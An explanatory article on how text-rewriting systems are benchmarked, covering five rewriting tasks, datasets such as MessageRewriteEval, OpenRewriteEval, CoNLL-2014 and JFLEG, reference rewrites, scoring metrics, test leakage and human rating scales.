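# Evaluating text rewriting systems: human-rated benchmarks for formalising, paraphrasing, shortening, elaborating and proofreading

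## Rewriting tasks and how they are tested

Text rewriting means producing a new version of an existing text on request, whether to make it more formal, paraphrase it, shorten it, elaborate on it or correct it. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many people have used large language models for this, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever the user types. Research on automatic rewriting began long before that, but Shu, Luo and colleagues note in *RewriteLM* (2023) that it mostly studied one kind of change at a time, within single sentences. A chatbot accepts any text and any request in plain English, so it is much more useful than those earlier systems but also much harder to test.

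The fullest public count of such requests comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. An automated classifier sorted one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans, and no researcher read any of them. In July 2025, writing made up 24% of all messages and about 40% of work-related ones. In about two thirds of the writing messages, or roughly one in six of all messages, users asked ChatGPT to change a text they had supplied. This overstates the share of rewriting requests, because it includes translation and the drafting of summaries and arguments. Editing or critiquing a supplied text, the category closest to the requests described below, made up about a tenth of all messages. Writing's share had fallen from 36% a year earlier, but total traffic grew more than fivefold, so the number of writing messages more than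 tripled.

Newer figures are similar. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still ranked writing among the top three uses of ChatGPT, which by then had more than a billion users. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that editing text made up almost a quarter of all usage of Microsoft's 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office workers. Students may be different. In the student messages studied in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), requests to rework a text's language were the smallest of five categories, though they clustered around writing-heavy courses.

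### One message, five requests

Suppose someone types this on a phone:

> hey Sam, cant make it thursday, my sons got a fever. could we maybe do friday instead? sorry for the late notice!

Here is one possible answer to each of five requests.

| Request | One possible rewrite |
|---|---|
| Formalise | Dear Sam, I am unable to attend on Thursday because my son has a fever. Would it be possible to meet on Friday instead? I apologise for the short notice. |
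| Paraphrase | Hi Sam, Thursday's not going to work, my son is running a temperature. Any chance we could try Friday? Sorry to tell you so late! |
| Shorten | Sam, can't do Thursday, son has a fever. Friday instead? Sorry! |
| Elaborate | Hey Sam, I can't make it on Thursday after all. My son's got a fever, so I need to stay home and look after him. Could we maybe do Friday instead, if that suits you? I'm sorry for the late notice, I know it's annoying when plans change! |
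| Proofread | Hey Sam, can't make it Thursday, my son's got a fever. Could we maybe do Friday instead? Sorry for the late notice! |

*Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MessageRewriteEval, a collection of short messages covering the same five tasks. The definitions here follow the paper's guidelines for contributors. Formalising gives a text formal vocabulary, impersonal phrasing and standard grammar while keeping its content. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the content, tone, format and length. Shortening makes the text simpler and more concise in the same tone and format. Elaborating adds relevant information and ideas in the same tone, without making up facts. Proofreading fixes errors of grammar, spelling and wording.

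Researchers call proofreading grammatical error correction, and they usually test it one sentence at a time. The proofread message in the table contains only minimal edits, the smallest changes that remove an error. It adds a few capitals and two apostrophes, but there is still no "I" before "can't", and a comma still joins what are really two sentences. A fluency edit goes further and makes the sentence sound natural, as in "I can't make it on Thursday because my son's got a fever." Whether that counts as proofreading depends on the user. A student handing in an essay would probably welcome it, while someone texting a friend might think it unnecessary. A system that is asked only to correct errors but also changes things that were not wrong is said to overcorrect.

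Simplification, a task related to shortening, means rewriting a text to make it easier to understand. Simplified texts tend to be only slightly shorter. Shu and colleagues report that in two standard collections of simplified sentences, TurkCorpus and ASSET, the simplified version is on average 12% to 14% shorter than the original, whereas the shortened messages that Zhu and colleagues collected are about 40% shorter. Explaining a hard word takes space, and very short texts can be hard to understand. For example, "Thurs off, son fever, Fri?" is a good shortening but a poor simplification.

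Users do not keep to these task boundaries. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), which classifies what people ask chatbots to do, gives "rephrase this paragraph in simpler terms" as an example of paraphrasing, though a researcher might well call it simplification. It classes requests to extend a text as writing new content, separate from editing and paraphrasing. This makes some sense, since elaboration is the only one of the five tasks that requires material the source does not contain. One student quoted in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* told ChatGPT to "reword this to add details" and then listed the food, decorations, tent rentals and hired help that $11,000 had paid for. Although the student asked for rewording, the task was elaboration. It was unusually safe because the student supplied the facts, so the model did not need to invent any.

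### Three demands on every rewrite

Whatever the request, a good rewrite does what the user asked, keeps the meaning and reads well. Shu and colleagues had experts rate five qualities that fit under these three requirements: following the instruction, preserving the content, adding nothing to it, coherence and fluency. The second requirement is called meaning preservation, the degree to which a rewrite has the same content as the original, with nothing lost, added or altered.

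A rewrite can meet any two of these and fail the remaining one. If a system is asked to formalise the message to Sam and returns it unchanged, it preserves the meaning but doesn't help the user. The failure is easier to miss when a rewrite follows the request but loses some of the meaning. Zhu and colleagues give the sentence "He likes the dogs a lot, according to his parents" and the paraphrase "He is fond of the dogs." The paraphrase is good English and changes the wording, as requested. They label it bad because it omits "according to his parents", so the reader can't tell that this is only what the parents say.

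The harder cases are those in which meeting one demand more fully makes another harder to meet, as can happen in shortening. The original message has 22 words and the version in the table has 11. "Can't do Thursday. Friday?" has only four, so it best meets the literal request, but it leaves out the fever and the apology. Even the 11-word version drops "maybe", which made the proposal of Friday tentative, and apologises without mentioning the late notice. These losses matter little if Sam is an old friend, but if Sam is a client, the apology was a main reason for writing.

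Formalising can go wrong in the same way. Shu and colleagues told the writers of their formal rewrites to make the text impersonal and avoid referring directly to the author or reader. Someone who followed that advice strictly would send Sam this: "Attendance on Thursday will not be possible owing to a child's illness." This is more formal than the version in the table, but it no longer says that the child is the writer's son or that he has a fever, and it is too impersonal to send to someone the writer knows.

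The definition of elaboration contains a conflict, because it calls for new information but forbids made-up facts. The version in the table adds that the sender needs to stay home and look after the boy. That is a reasonable guess, but the other parent might be at home and the sender might simply not want to pass on an infection. A strict reader would count the sentence as an invention. Yet an elaboration that adds nothing is padding and reads badly. A benchmark's designers have to decide where to draw the line between a natural inference and a fabrication, and they can reasonably disagree.

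Even proofreading involves some judgment about what the writer meant. "My sons got a fever" is correct English if the sender has more than one son. Adding an apostrophe ("My son's got a fever") changes the meaning to one son. All five rewrites in the table add it, probably correctly, since the same sender also left the apostrophe out of "can't".

### Why there is no answer key

Most rewriting requests have many right answers, so they are harder to mark against a list than arithmetic problems, which have only one. The formal message to Sam has four parts: the refusal, the reason, the proposal and the apology. If each part has only four acceptable phrasings, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 acceptable messages, before anyone changes the order of the parts. Proofreading allows the fewest answers, though one careful proofreader would leave the comma after "Thursday" and another would replace it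 with a full stop. Elaboration allows the most, since there is no natural limit to what one might add.

Scoring is still not arbitrary, since a rewrite that changes the day of a meeting is wrong regardless of taste. The difficulty is that a tester can recognise a good rewrite but cannot list all the good ones beforehand.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare systems on equal terms. In rewriting, an item normally has three parts: the source text, which the system has to rewrite; the instruction, such as "make this more formal"; and the reference rewrite, a version written by a person and kept as an example of a good answer. The system receives only the source text and the instruction, and the text it produces is the output.

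The instruction matters as much as the source text. Shu and colleagues illustrate this by pairing a paragraph about feeding children with two instructions. The sample answer is a paragraph in plain words when the instruction is to make the text easy to understand, and a single sentence when the instruction is to summarise. Neither answer would satisfy the other instruction.

The plain-words sample answer changes the meaning of its source. The source paragraph lists fats and sugars as one of the basic food groups. The simplified version lists five groups, with fruits in place of fats and sugars, yet its next sentence calls chocolate "a fat and sugar food". A reference rewrite is one person's attempt at the task and can contain the same faults the benchmark is meant to detect, which is a good reason not to treat it as the truth.

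One of the two basic ways to score an output is to compare it with the reference rewrite, usually with an automatic metric, a formula or small trained model that gives a score without a human rater. Many of these metrics count the words or phrases that the two texts share. This costs little and gives the same result every time, but a text can be rewritten well in many ways, and a good output may share few words with the reference. If the reference is "I am unable to attend on Thursday", the output "I cannot be present on Thursday" is just as good but shares only three of its seven words. "I am able to attend on Thursday" shares six and means the opposite. Real metrics are more sophisticated than this simple count, but the same problem affects them.

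The other way is to ask people. A reader can see that "cannot be present" is fine and "able to attend" is wrong. But human ratings are slow and expensive, so they usually cover only a small part of a benchmark. Shu and colleagues ran their automatic metrics over all 1,629 items of OpenRewriteEval, their collection of mostly longer passages, and had five language experts rate outputs for a random 80 of them. Readers also disagree, so careful studies report an agreement coefficient, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance. Some researchers now use a language model in place of human raters, which raises the separate question of how well its ratings match people's.

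### Two meanings of "human-rated"

Researchers can call a rewriting benchmark human-rated because people checked its examples or because people rated the systems' outputs, and the difference affects how much weight a score deserves. MessageRewriteEval is human-rated in the first sense. Its messages and rewrites came from people's daily use, and human raters reviewed the pairs for quality. But when Zhu and colleagues tested systems, their scores came from automatic metrics and from a language model that labelled each output good or bad. They looked through some results themselves and noticed that outputs with unusually heavy changes often contained invented content, but no human ratings went into the scores.

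Other studies are human-rated in the sense that people judged what the systems wrote. The five experts rated 80 items for Shu and colleagues, and their ratings are direct evidence of how good the outputs seemed to informed readers.

Checking the examples is worthwhile because a benchmark full of bad reference rewrites would reward bad outputs, but it doesn't solve the problem that a text can have many good rewrites. Even if people approved every reference rewrite in a collection, a metric that counts shared words would still give a higher score to "I am able to attend on Thursday".

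## Source texts, instructions and reference rewrites

Benchmark designers find source texts, attach an instruction to each, have people write reference rewrites and check the result. Their choices at each step affect what the test can show. The same proofreading system can look competent on learners' essays and poor on web pages, and "shorten" can mean cutting a fifth of the words in one benchmark and two fifths in another.

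### Finding source texts

Most research on proofreading has used essays by people who are learning English. *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known test set of this kind, built for a competition among research teams. Twenty-five students at the National University of Singapore, all non-native speakers, each wrote two essays, one about genetic testing and one about social media. The 50 essays contain 1,312 sentences and about 30,000 words. A university lecturer and a freelance linguist, both native speakers, independently corrected all the essays and sorted the errors into 28 types. One type, "unclear meaning", covers passages that nobody could correct without asking the writer.

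Learner essays suit a small test because most of their sentences contain errors. Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020), in *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, found errors in 76% of the sentences in CoNLL-2014, a test set of learner essays. Much of the text people want to proofread has fewer errors, so the researchers built another test set, CWEB, from paragraphs on 1,078 randomly chosen websites. Two trained correctors made minimal edits to its 13,574 sentences, and only about a quarter needed any.

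This difference had a large effect on the systems' precision, the share of their changes that a human corrector also made. The better of two leading systems of the time had a precision of 45% on CoNLL-2014 and 20% on CWEB, and the other had 43% and 11%. Flachs and colleagues attributed much of the drop to overcorrection.

Some of the drop occurs because fewer of the web sentences contain errors. Suppose a system correctly fixes one error in half of the faulty sentences and makes one needless change in a tenth of the correct ones. In 100 learner sentences, 76 of them faulty, it makes 38 good changes and two or three bad ones. In 100 web sentences, 25 of them faulty, it makes about 12 good changes and seven or eight bad ones. Its precision falls from over 90% to about 60%, even though it behaves the same way in both cases. A test set of learner essays therefore makes overcorrection hard to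 see, though a fluent writer using a proofreading tool would notice it often.

The way designers sample texts can also distort the error rate. One earlier set took sentences that Wikipedia editors had changed, and 82% of them contain errors, far more than in ordinary Wikipedia articles. CWEB avoids this problem, but Flachs and colleagues shuffled its sentences before publishing them, to avoid copyright problems, although their correctors had seen whole paragraphs. A corrector may have correctly changed a verb to the past tense to match the previous sentence, but a system given only that sentence can't detect the error.

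The two Google benchmarks from 2023, which cover the other rewriting tasks, use very different texts. Zhu and colleagues collected 1,035 real messages that people donated, averaging ten words each. Shu and colleagues used 1,629 texts averaging 133 words, many of them from existing collections of news stories, Wikipedia articles, old books, patents, American legislative bills, government reports, scientific papers, Reddit posts, reviews and emails from the energy company Enron. The table gives the number of items for each task and their average length in words before and after the human rewrite.

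| Task | MessageRewriteEval: items | Words | OpenRewriteEval: items | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formalise | 177 | 9 → 12 | 200 | 115 → 119 |
| Paraphrase | 151 | 10 → 11 | 102 | 211 → 196 |
| Shorten | 221 | 10 → 6 | 102 | 211 → 166 |
| Elaborate | 206 | 9 → 29 | 102 | 211 → 378 |
| Proofread | 280 | 11 → 10 | none | |
| Mixed requests, Wikipedia texts | none | | 606 | 103 → 98 |
| Mixed requests, other texts | none | | 517 | 128 → 146 |
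| All | 1,035 | 10 → 14 | 1,629 | 133 → 144 |

Rewrites of short messages are easy to judge because a ten-word message contains only two or three facts, and a reader can quickly check whether the rewrite kept them all. Longer passages are needed to test whether a system keeps a consistent tone over several paragraphs or reorganises an argument sensibly, but they make errors easier to miss, such as one dropped qualification in 200 words. Many of the long passages are also finished, published prose. People do ask chatbots to rework published text, but they probably ask more often about their own drafts, which patents and bills represent poorly.

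In OpenRewriteEval, the source texts for paraphrasing, shortening and elaborating have exactly the same average length, so they are almost certainly the same 102 passages. This is a sensible design, because if a system shortens well but elaborates badly, differences in the source texts can't be the reason. But 102 passages is a small sample. If a system succeeds on 80% of them, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between competing systems.

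Designers can also have a language model write the source texts, as the makers of WRAVAL, a test for writing assistants, did.

### Attaching instructions

The simplest approach is to write a few versions of the same request and reuse them. Zhu and colleagues did this for all five tasks, with instructions such as "Make the text more concise" and "Make the text shorter". Shu and colleagues did it for formalising, paraphrasing and shortening. This makes results easy to interpret, because a system's failure to shorten a text has little to do with misunderstanding the request. The wording still needs care. One of Shu and colleagues' shortening instructions asks for better "accuracy, clarity, and conciseness", so a system could follow it by adding a few words to make an unclear sentence clear.

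For the rest of OpenRewriteEval, people read each source text, thought of a suitable instruction and carried it out. Their instructions included "Rewrite to haiku", "Create bullet points from text" and "Change the name to Horton Beach throughout the text". This variety is closer to what people type into a chatbot, but it makes the average score hard to interpret because replacing a name and writing a haiku are very different tasks.

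Whether an elaboration task is fair depends heavily on the instruction. In OpenRewriteEval the requests are specific, for example "Elaborate on advantages of JavaScript". The answer needs facts from outside the source text, but anyone can look them up, so the rule against made-up facts is fair. In MessageRewriteEval the request is usually just "Expand this text", and the average message grows from nine words to 29. People who expand their own message know why they are late or what the party was like, but a system can't look up such details and can only pad or guess. Comparing its output with the human version will therefore penalise it for missing details it was never given.

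Older test sets often have no instructions, because their designers built them for systems that did only one task. In *EditEval*, Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues (2024) collected such sets, added some new data and wrote three to 11 instructions for each of seven editing tasks. They found that the best wording for one model did not necessarily work well for another. A benchmark with one wording per task therefore partly measures how well each model suits that wording.

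Some of the reused data was not collected for rewriting. EditEval's paraphrasing items come from a collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues kept the pairs with the highest rating. The two sentences in each pair mean the same thing, but no one produced the second by rewriting the first.

### Writing the reference rewrites

People who write reference rewrites need to know how much they may change, and designers have given them contradictory advice. Shu and colleagues asked for "maximum word change" as long as the content survived. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017), who collected corrections of learners' sentences for *JFLEG*, told their writers to keep as much of the original as possible. Both policies suit their purposes, since people want new words in a paraphrase but mostly not in a correction. But the choice of policy affects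 the reference rewrites and any scores based on them.

Some texts, such as patents, are hard to make more formal. When a text already met the instruction to formalise, Shu and colleagues had the writer keep it as the reference rewrite and write a less formal version as the source text. The advantage is that the reference was written by someone who needed it to be formal.

The weakness is that the informal text is artificial. The writers followed instructions to use everyday words and contractions, mention the writer and the reader where appropriate, and break up stiff sentences. A system could undo much of this by expanding contractions and choosing longer words. Real informal writing, like the message to Sam, has missing apostrophes and run-together sentences, and it reflects a relationship between writer and reader. The instructions can also change the meaning. One of their examples turns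 "It is believed that" into "I think that", which replaces a widely held belief with the writer's own. When the pair is reversed, the reference turns one person's opinion into general belief, and a system that preserves the meaning by writing "In my view" will match it less well than one that writes "It is believed that".

Sudha Rao and Joel Tetreault released GYAFC, the best-known collection for formalising, in 2018. It contains about 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences. The informal sentences come from real posts on the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers, and paid writers produced the formal versions, with four for each sentence in the test set. Because every item is a single sentence, the collection can't be used to test whether a system keeps up a formal tone through a whole letter.

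#### Minimal and fluency edits

In proofreading, the main choice is between minimal and fluency edits. Napoles and colleagues give the example of a learner's sentence, "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it". Minimal edits turn this into "create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it", which is grammatical but odd. Fluency edits turn it into "create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it". Napoles and colleagues argued that existing test sets, especially CoNLL-2014, rewarded only minimal edits, and built JFLEG to allow fluency edits.

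JFLEG contains 1,511 sentences that learners wrote for the TOEFL English exam. Fifty crowd workers in the United States, who had passed a five-sentence trial, wrote a total of four corrections per sentence. Their instructions were to make the sentence sound natural to a native speaker without making unnecessary changes, and to leave it alone if it was already fine.

Two of the paper's authors then examined 100 randomly chosen pairs of original and corrected sentences. They found at least one minimal edit in 69% of the corrections and a fluency edit in 25%, with 17% containing both. About half of the corrections therefore contained only minimal edits, 8% only fluency edits and 23% neither. Even when the original sounded awkward, the workers made a fluency edit only 38% of the time, and 23% of the corrected sentences still sounded awkward. The JFLEG workers were free to improve the style but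 mostly chose not to, perhaps because they had conflicting instructions.

Still, changing the test set reordered the systems. Napoles and colleagues ran four of them on JFLEG and scored them with the edit-matching measure from the 2014 competition. AMU, a system from a Polish university, had the highest score on CoNLL-2014 and the lowest on JFLEG. A neural system from Cambridge came third on CoNLL-2014 but first on JFLEG when two people ranked the outputs. This doesn't prove that the type of reference was responsible, because the sentences also differed and AMU's developers had tuned it to the edit-matching measure. But it does show that which proofreading system is best can depend on whose corrections count as correct.

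#### Simplifying, shortening and expanding

Early research on simplification took its reference rewrites from Simple English Wikipedia, a version for readers with limited English, by matching its sentences with sentences in the ordinary English Wikipedia. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues recount that many of the matched sentences were no simpler than the originals or covered only part of them. TurkCorpus replaced them with eight human simplifications of each sentence, but only ones that neither deleted content nor split the sentence. A system that split long sentences, one of the most obvious ways to make them easier, would therefore match TurkCorpus badly. ASSET has ten simplifications for each of the same 2,359 sentences and allows a much broader range of changes.

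Shortening has a similar pair of test sets. *Conciseness* (Stahlberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as making a sentence less wordy without changing its meaning, intent or sentiment. Both test sets use the same 2,000 grammatical Wikipedia sentences of at least 15 words. For Concise-Lite, two people shortened each sentence with minimal changes. For Concise-Full, five people shortened each sentence and could rewrite more freely. The average sentence of about 24 words became 11% shorter in Concise-Lite and 15% shorter in Concise-Full. The cut in MessageRewriteEval is 40%, so a system that learned to shorten from those messages would delete too much by the standard of *Conciseness*.

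In *A Benchmark for Text Expansion*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) study a narrow form of elaboration, in which a system may insert descriptive words and phrases anywhere in a sentence but must keep every original word in the original order. For example, "My favorite sport is basketball" might become "My favorite sport of all time is basketball". They produced millions of pairs automatically from web text, mostly by cutting modifiers out of existing sentences. People then revised a sample of 2,000 English pairs and 2,000 Chinese pairs for the test set. Before this revision, a typical sentence in the English sample grew from 14 words to 25, with insertions in three or four places.

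Because of the rule, a simple program can check that nothing is missing, which no other rewriting task allows. The rule does not prevent false additions, however. One of the paper's examples expands a Chinese sentence about the badminton player Lin Dan winning the Olympic title in London. The expanded version keeps every word of the source text but describes him as being in his thirties, when he was 28.

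### Checking the references

Designers check references before, during and after the writing. Napoles and colleagues checked beforehand, through the trial they set their crowd workers. Chen and colleagues checked partway through, when three people judged whether the longer text in each automatically produced pair was fluent and whether the additions fitted the source. In English 91% of the pairs passed both tests and in Chinese 88%. Five experienced annotators then improved the texts by hand.

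An automatic check is also possible using an entailment score, which is a model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that one text follows from another. Shu and colleagues computed this score for their own human-written pairs. The average score for the reference following from the source text was 1.00 for paraphrasing and shortening, 0.92 for elaborating and 0.87 for formalising.

The figure for formalising is about what one would expect if the reversed pairs had sometimes shifted the meaning. But Zhu and colleagues got an even lower 0.79 for formalised messages, and their guidelines have no reversal rule, so the scoring model may be less accurate on informal text. The figures for elaborating are surprisingly high, because an elaboration should add information that doesn't follow from the source. Yet passages that had doubled in length scored 0.92, and messages that had tripled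 scored 0.95. Either the writers added mostly padding or the scoring model fails to detect additions. In both cases the score is weak evidence that nobody made anything up.

Some references still contain faults after all these checks. Stahlberg and colleagues give an example from Concise-Lite in which someone cut "areas" from "the Chicago and Washington, D.C., areas" but left "the", which made the reference ungrammatical. When experts rated a sample of outputs for Shu and colleagues, the human rewrites in the sample also scored slightly below full marks for following the instruction.

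### Why one reference is too few

A single faulty reference does limited damage, but even a good reference is only one of many good answers, which is a larger problem. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, measured how serious this problem is for proofreading, the task with the fewest acceptable answers. They collected corrections of the 50 essays from the 2014 competition from ten native speakers of British English: the two official correctors, Bryant himself and seven freelancers. Each person corrected all the essays separately.

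One student wrote "To put it in the nutshell" and argued that anyone who takes a genetic test "should have the obligation" to share "the genetic testing result" with relatives. The ten correctors produced ten different sentences, and almost all of their choices are defensible. Most changed "the nutshell" to "a nutshell", two shortened the phrase to "In a nutshell", one replaced it with "In summary" and one left it alone. Four changed "have the obligation" to "be obliged" or "be obligated". Half left "testing result" as it was, and the others wrote "test results", "testing results" or "test result".

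The ten correctors also differed in how much they corrected overall, making between 2,391 and 5,560 edits each. One of the two official correctors made the fewest, and the other made fewer than seven of the ten. The references the field had been using therefore came from people who corrected relatively little.

To see what this does to scores, it helps to know how the competition's scorer works. It compares edits. Precision (P) is the share of a corrector's edits that also appear in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's edits that the corrector made. The two are combined into a number called F0.5, which gives precision twice the weight of recall, because users mind a wrong correction more than a missed one:

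F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

The seventh of the ten correctors changed only "the nutshell" to "a nutshell", while the ninth also changed "testing" to "test". If the ninth is the reference, the seventh has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½, which gives an F0.5 of 0.83. If the seventh is the reference, the ninth has a precision of ½ and a recall of 1, which gives 0.56. Both sentences are good, but the score falls more for making a change that isn't in the reference than for missing one that is.

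When there are several references, the scorer compares a sentence with each of them and keeps the best result. Bryant and Ng scored each person against every possible group of the others, and did the same for the leading systems from the competition. The table shows the average scores, from 0 to 100.

| Number of references | Human corrector | Best system of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 | 28.2 |
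| 2 | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 42.7 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| 9 | 72.6 | 53.5 |

A competent native speaker scores below 50 out of 100 against one other competent native speaker's edits, but 73 against the edits of nine others. The best system gains about as much from the extra references, so its score of 28 against a single reference makes it look far worse than it is. Bryant and Ng suggest dividing a system's score by the human score for the same number of references, which puts the best system at 74% of human performance. This is fairer, though it still measures overlap with other people's edits and not the quality of the text.

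The best system's score also depended on which of the ten people supplied the single reference, ranging from 23.7 to 30.7. The lowest and highest scores came from using the two official correctors' versions as the reference.

Some of the gap between 73 and 100 comes from people overlooking errors, not from equally good alternatives. The corrector who left "in the nutshell" alone may have missed it. Bryant and Ng show another sentence, "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today", which one of the ten correctors left unchanged. "A vital important role" is hard to defend, so in that case the low agreement reflects a mistake. The human score estimates what a good but fallible proofreader would get, and a system could legitimately exceed it.

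JFLEG independently supports these numbers. Its four corrections of a sentence differ from one another by 15 characters on average, more than they differ from the original. For 36% of the sentences, at least two workers wrote identical corrections. A human correction scored 63 against the other three, close to the 62 that Bryant and Ng found with three references.

The number of references needed depends on the task. Bryant and Ng found that, with nine references, people scored almost 90 on errors such as a missing plural "s", which usually have only one correction, but much lower on word choice and word order. Rewriting tasks other than proofreading consist almost entirely of word choice and word order, so they should need more references than proofreading, but they often have fewer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Grammar Error Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists two references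 for the original CoNLL-2014 data, four for JFLEG and five for the test set of a 2019 competition. Simplification datasets have more, with eight in TurkCorpus and ten in ASSET. MessageRewriteEval and OpenRewriteEval have one per item, even for elaboration, where two good answers may share hardly any of the added words.

Results on the conciseness sets suggest how much the number of references matters outside proofreading. Stahlberg and colleagues tested nine systems on the same sentences, and all nine scored higher against the five references of Concise-Full than against the two of Concise-Lite. The best score rose from 19 to 28. Some of the increase probably comes from the greater freedom that the writers of Concise-Full had, rather than from the extra references.

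The obvious remedy is to collect more references, but this takes time. Bryant and Ng's correctors needed about 45 minutes per essay, or nearly 40 hours each for 1,312 sentences. The gains also shrink quickly, with a second reference adding 11 points to the average human score and a ninth adding only one. Bryant and Ng suggest that ten essays with many corrections may be enough for future tests, since the overall pattern was the same on that smaller set. But two of the three leading systems swapped places on it, so a benchmark meant to distinguish systems of similar quality needs more text and more references.

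### Old test sets in new training data

A test set is also less useful if its answers appear in a system's training data, a problem researchers call leakage. The National University of Singapore's *CoNLL-2014 Shared Task* (2014) page offers the test essays for download with the official corrections, and Bryant and Ng put all ten sets of corrections online the following year. Web text used to train language models since then may include both the essays and the corrections.

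Leakage can inflate rewriting scores. A system that was not trained on the references will often choose good wordings that differ from theirs, and so get a middling score, while a system that has memorised them can reproduce their exact wording. A score far above what people get against the same references is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove leakage, because developers can also adapt a system to the habits of a test's correctors. Napoles and colleagues worried in 2017 that the field was already doing this with CoNLL-2014.

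One protection is to keep the references private. Napoles and colleagues at first held back 747 of their sentences, but these are now public, and EditEval includes them. The organisers of the 2019 competition still hadn't released the corrections of their test set a year later, so Flachs and colleagues had to use the development data to compare the competition's texts with others. But when references are private, outsiders can't find faults in them, such as the stray "the".

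Keeping the references private also fails when they were public before the benchmark existed. In the reversed pairs in OpenRewriteEval, the references are original texts from sources such as Wikipedia, which a language model may have been trained on many times. A model asked to make the informal version more formal could partly recall the original, which would look like skill at formalising. The donated messages in MessageRewriteEval carry less of this risk, since private messages are unlikely to have been on the web before.

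Using new texts is the surest way to prevent systems from having trained on the test material. Ng and colleagues commissioned new essays for their 2014 competition, so no team could have trained on them. To do the same for each new generation of models, a benchmark's designers would have to pay for new source texts and several new reference rewrites.

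## What raters are asked to judge

Human raters can recognise a good rewrite even when it matches none of the reference rewrites, but they need a specific question. If researchers only ask "Is this rewrite good?", one rater will think about grammar and another about whether an apology in the original is still there. Most studies therefore split quality into several criteria and define the points on a scale for each. These definitions differ enough that a rewrite can get full marks for meaning under one study's guide and none under another's.

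### The OpenRewriteEval scales

Shu and colleagues had five language experts rate 80 OpenRewriteEval items, giving each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on five criteria. This table condenses the definitions in the rating guide.

| Criterion | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction success | Follows the instruction, perhaps with minor deviations | Follows it partly, with significant deviations | Largely ignores it |
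| Content preservation | Keeps everything, or loses one or two elements of the meaning | Keeps about half | Is unrelated to the source text, or hard to recognise as a version of it |
| Factuality | Adds nothing, or only something unimportant or hard to check | Adds significant statements, which may be inaccurate | Is mostly wrong or made up |
| Coherence | Is easy to understand on its own | Takes some effort to understand | Is very hard to understand without the source text |
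| Fluency | Has at most one or two errors, none serious | Has several errors that hardly hinder reading | Has so many errors that parts are hard to understand |

The top mark of 2 for content preservation is generous. A rater could give it to "He is fond of the dogs", the paraphrase that drops "according to his parents", because it loses only one element of the meaning. Zhu and colleagues used that paraphrase as an example of a bad rewrite. Allowing one lost element makes sense for a passage of 200 words, but a ten-word message contains only two or three. The scale also has no mark for a rewrite that loses a quarter of the content, which is too incomplete for a 2 and too complete for a 1, and the guide has no rule for which way to round.

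### Which criteria separate the systems

The experts rated rewrites by people and by five systems. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. Alpaca 13B is a version of Meta's LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples of following instructions, and Alpaca-PaLM 2 is a Google model trained on the same examples. Shu and colleagues made the two Rewrite models by training the Google model on rewriting examples. They trained one of them further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for outputs that an automatic scorer rated highly. All five systems are old by now, so the table is more useful for showing how the criteria work in practice than for comparing current systems.

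| Writer | Instruction success | Content preservation | Factuality | Coherence | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 1.833 | 1.949 | 1.985 | 1.990 | 1.990 | 1.949 |
| Alpaca 13B | 1.441 | 1.754 | 1.934 | 1.962 | 1.977 | 1.814 |
| Alpaca-PaLM 2 | 1.489 | 1.719 | 1.990 | 2 | 2 | 1.839 |
| ChatGPT | 1.478 | 1.775 | 1.959 | 1.962 | 1.975 | 1.830 |
| Rewrite-PaLM 2 | 1.641 | 1.777 | 1.927 | 2 | 2 | 1.869 |
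| Rewrite-PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning | 1.648 | 1.835 | 1.959 | 1.985 | 2 | 1.886 |

Every writer, human or machine, scored at least 1.96 out of 2 for coherence and fluency, so these two criteria barely distinguish the systems. Factuality scores are nearly as close together, and one system slightly outscored the human writers. The gap between the best and worst system is 0.21 for instruction success and 0.12 for content preservation, but only 0.06 for factuality, 0.04 for coherence and 0.03 for fluency. Over 80 items, the instruction success gap is equivalent to one extra mark on about 17 items, and the fluency gap to about two marks in total.

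The averages in the last column hide most of this, because two fifths of each average comes from criteria on which everyone does equally well. The best system trails the human writers by 0.19 on instruction success but by only 0.06 on average, so someone who looked only at the averages would think the systems had almost caught up with people.

Fluency scores reach a ceiling partly because language models write fluent English and partly because a text with two mistakes can still get full marks. Raters using a stricter scale might have found more differences, though probably not many.

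The sample is also too small to compare the tasks. We would expect 80 randomly chosen items to include about ten formalising requests, five each for paraphrasing, shortening and elaborating, and 55 mixed requests, so we can't tell from the table whether a system is good at shortening but bad at elaborating.

### Criteria that conflict

According to the rating guide, a fully factual rewrite contains only information from the source text, but an elaboration is supposed to add true information. If the request is "Elaborate on advantages of JavaScript", a good writer would add true advantages that the source text doesn't mention, and a rater who followed the guide would have to deduct a mark for them. A writer who repeated the source text in twice as many words would get full marks for factuality.

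The experts probably didn't apply the rule this strictly. The human writers scored 1.985, so they lost only about one mark over the 80 items. If the sample contained five elaborations and each had lost a mark, the score could not have exceeded 1.94. Perhaps the experts judged whether the additions were true, since the paper's main text describes the criterion as accuracy and truthfulness. Every true addition meets that definition but not the guide's, so a benchmark that includes elaboration should have raters judge separately whether additions are true and whether they are relevant.

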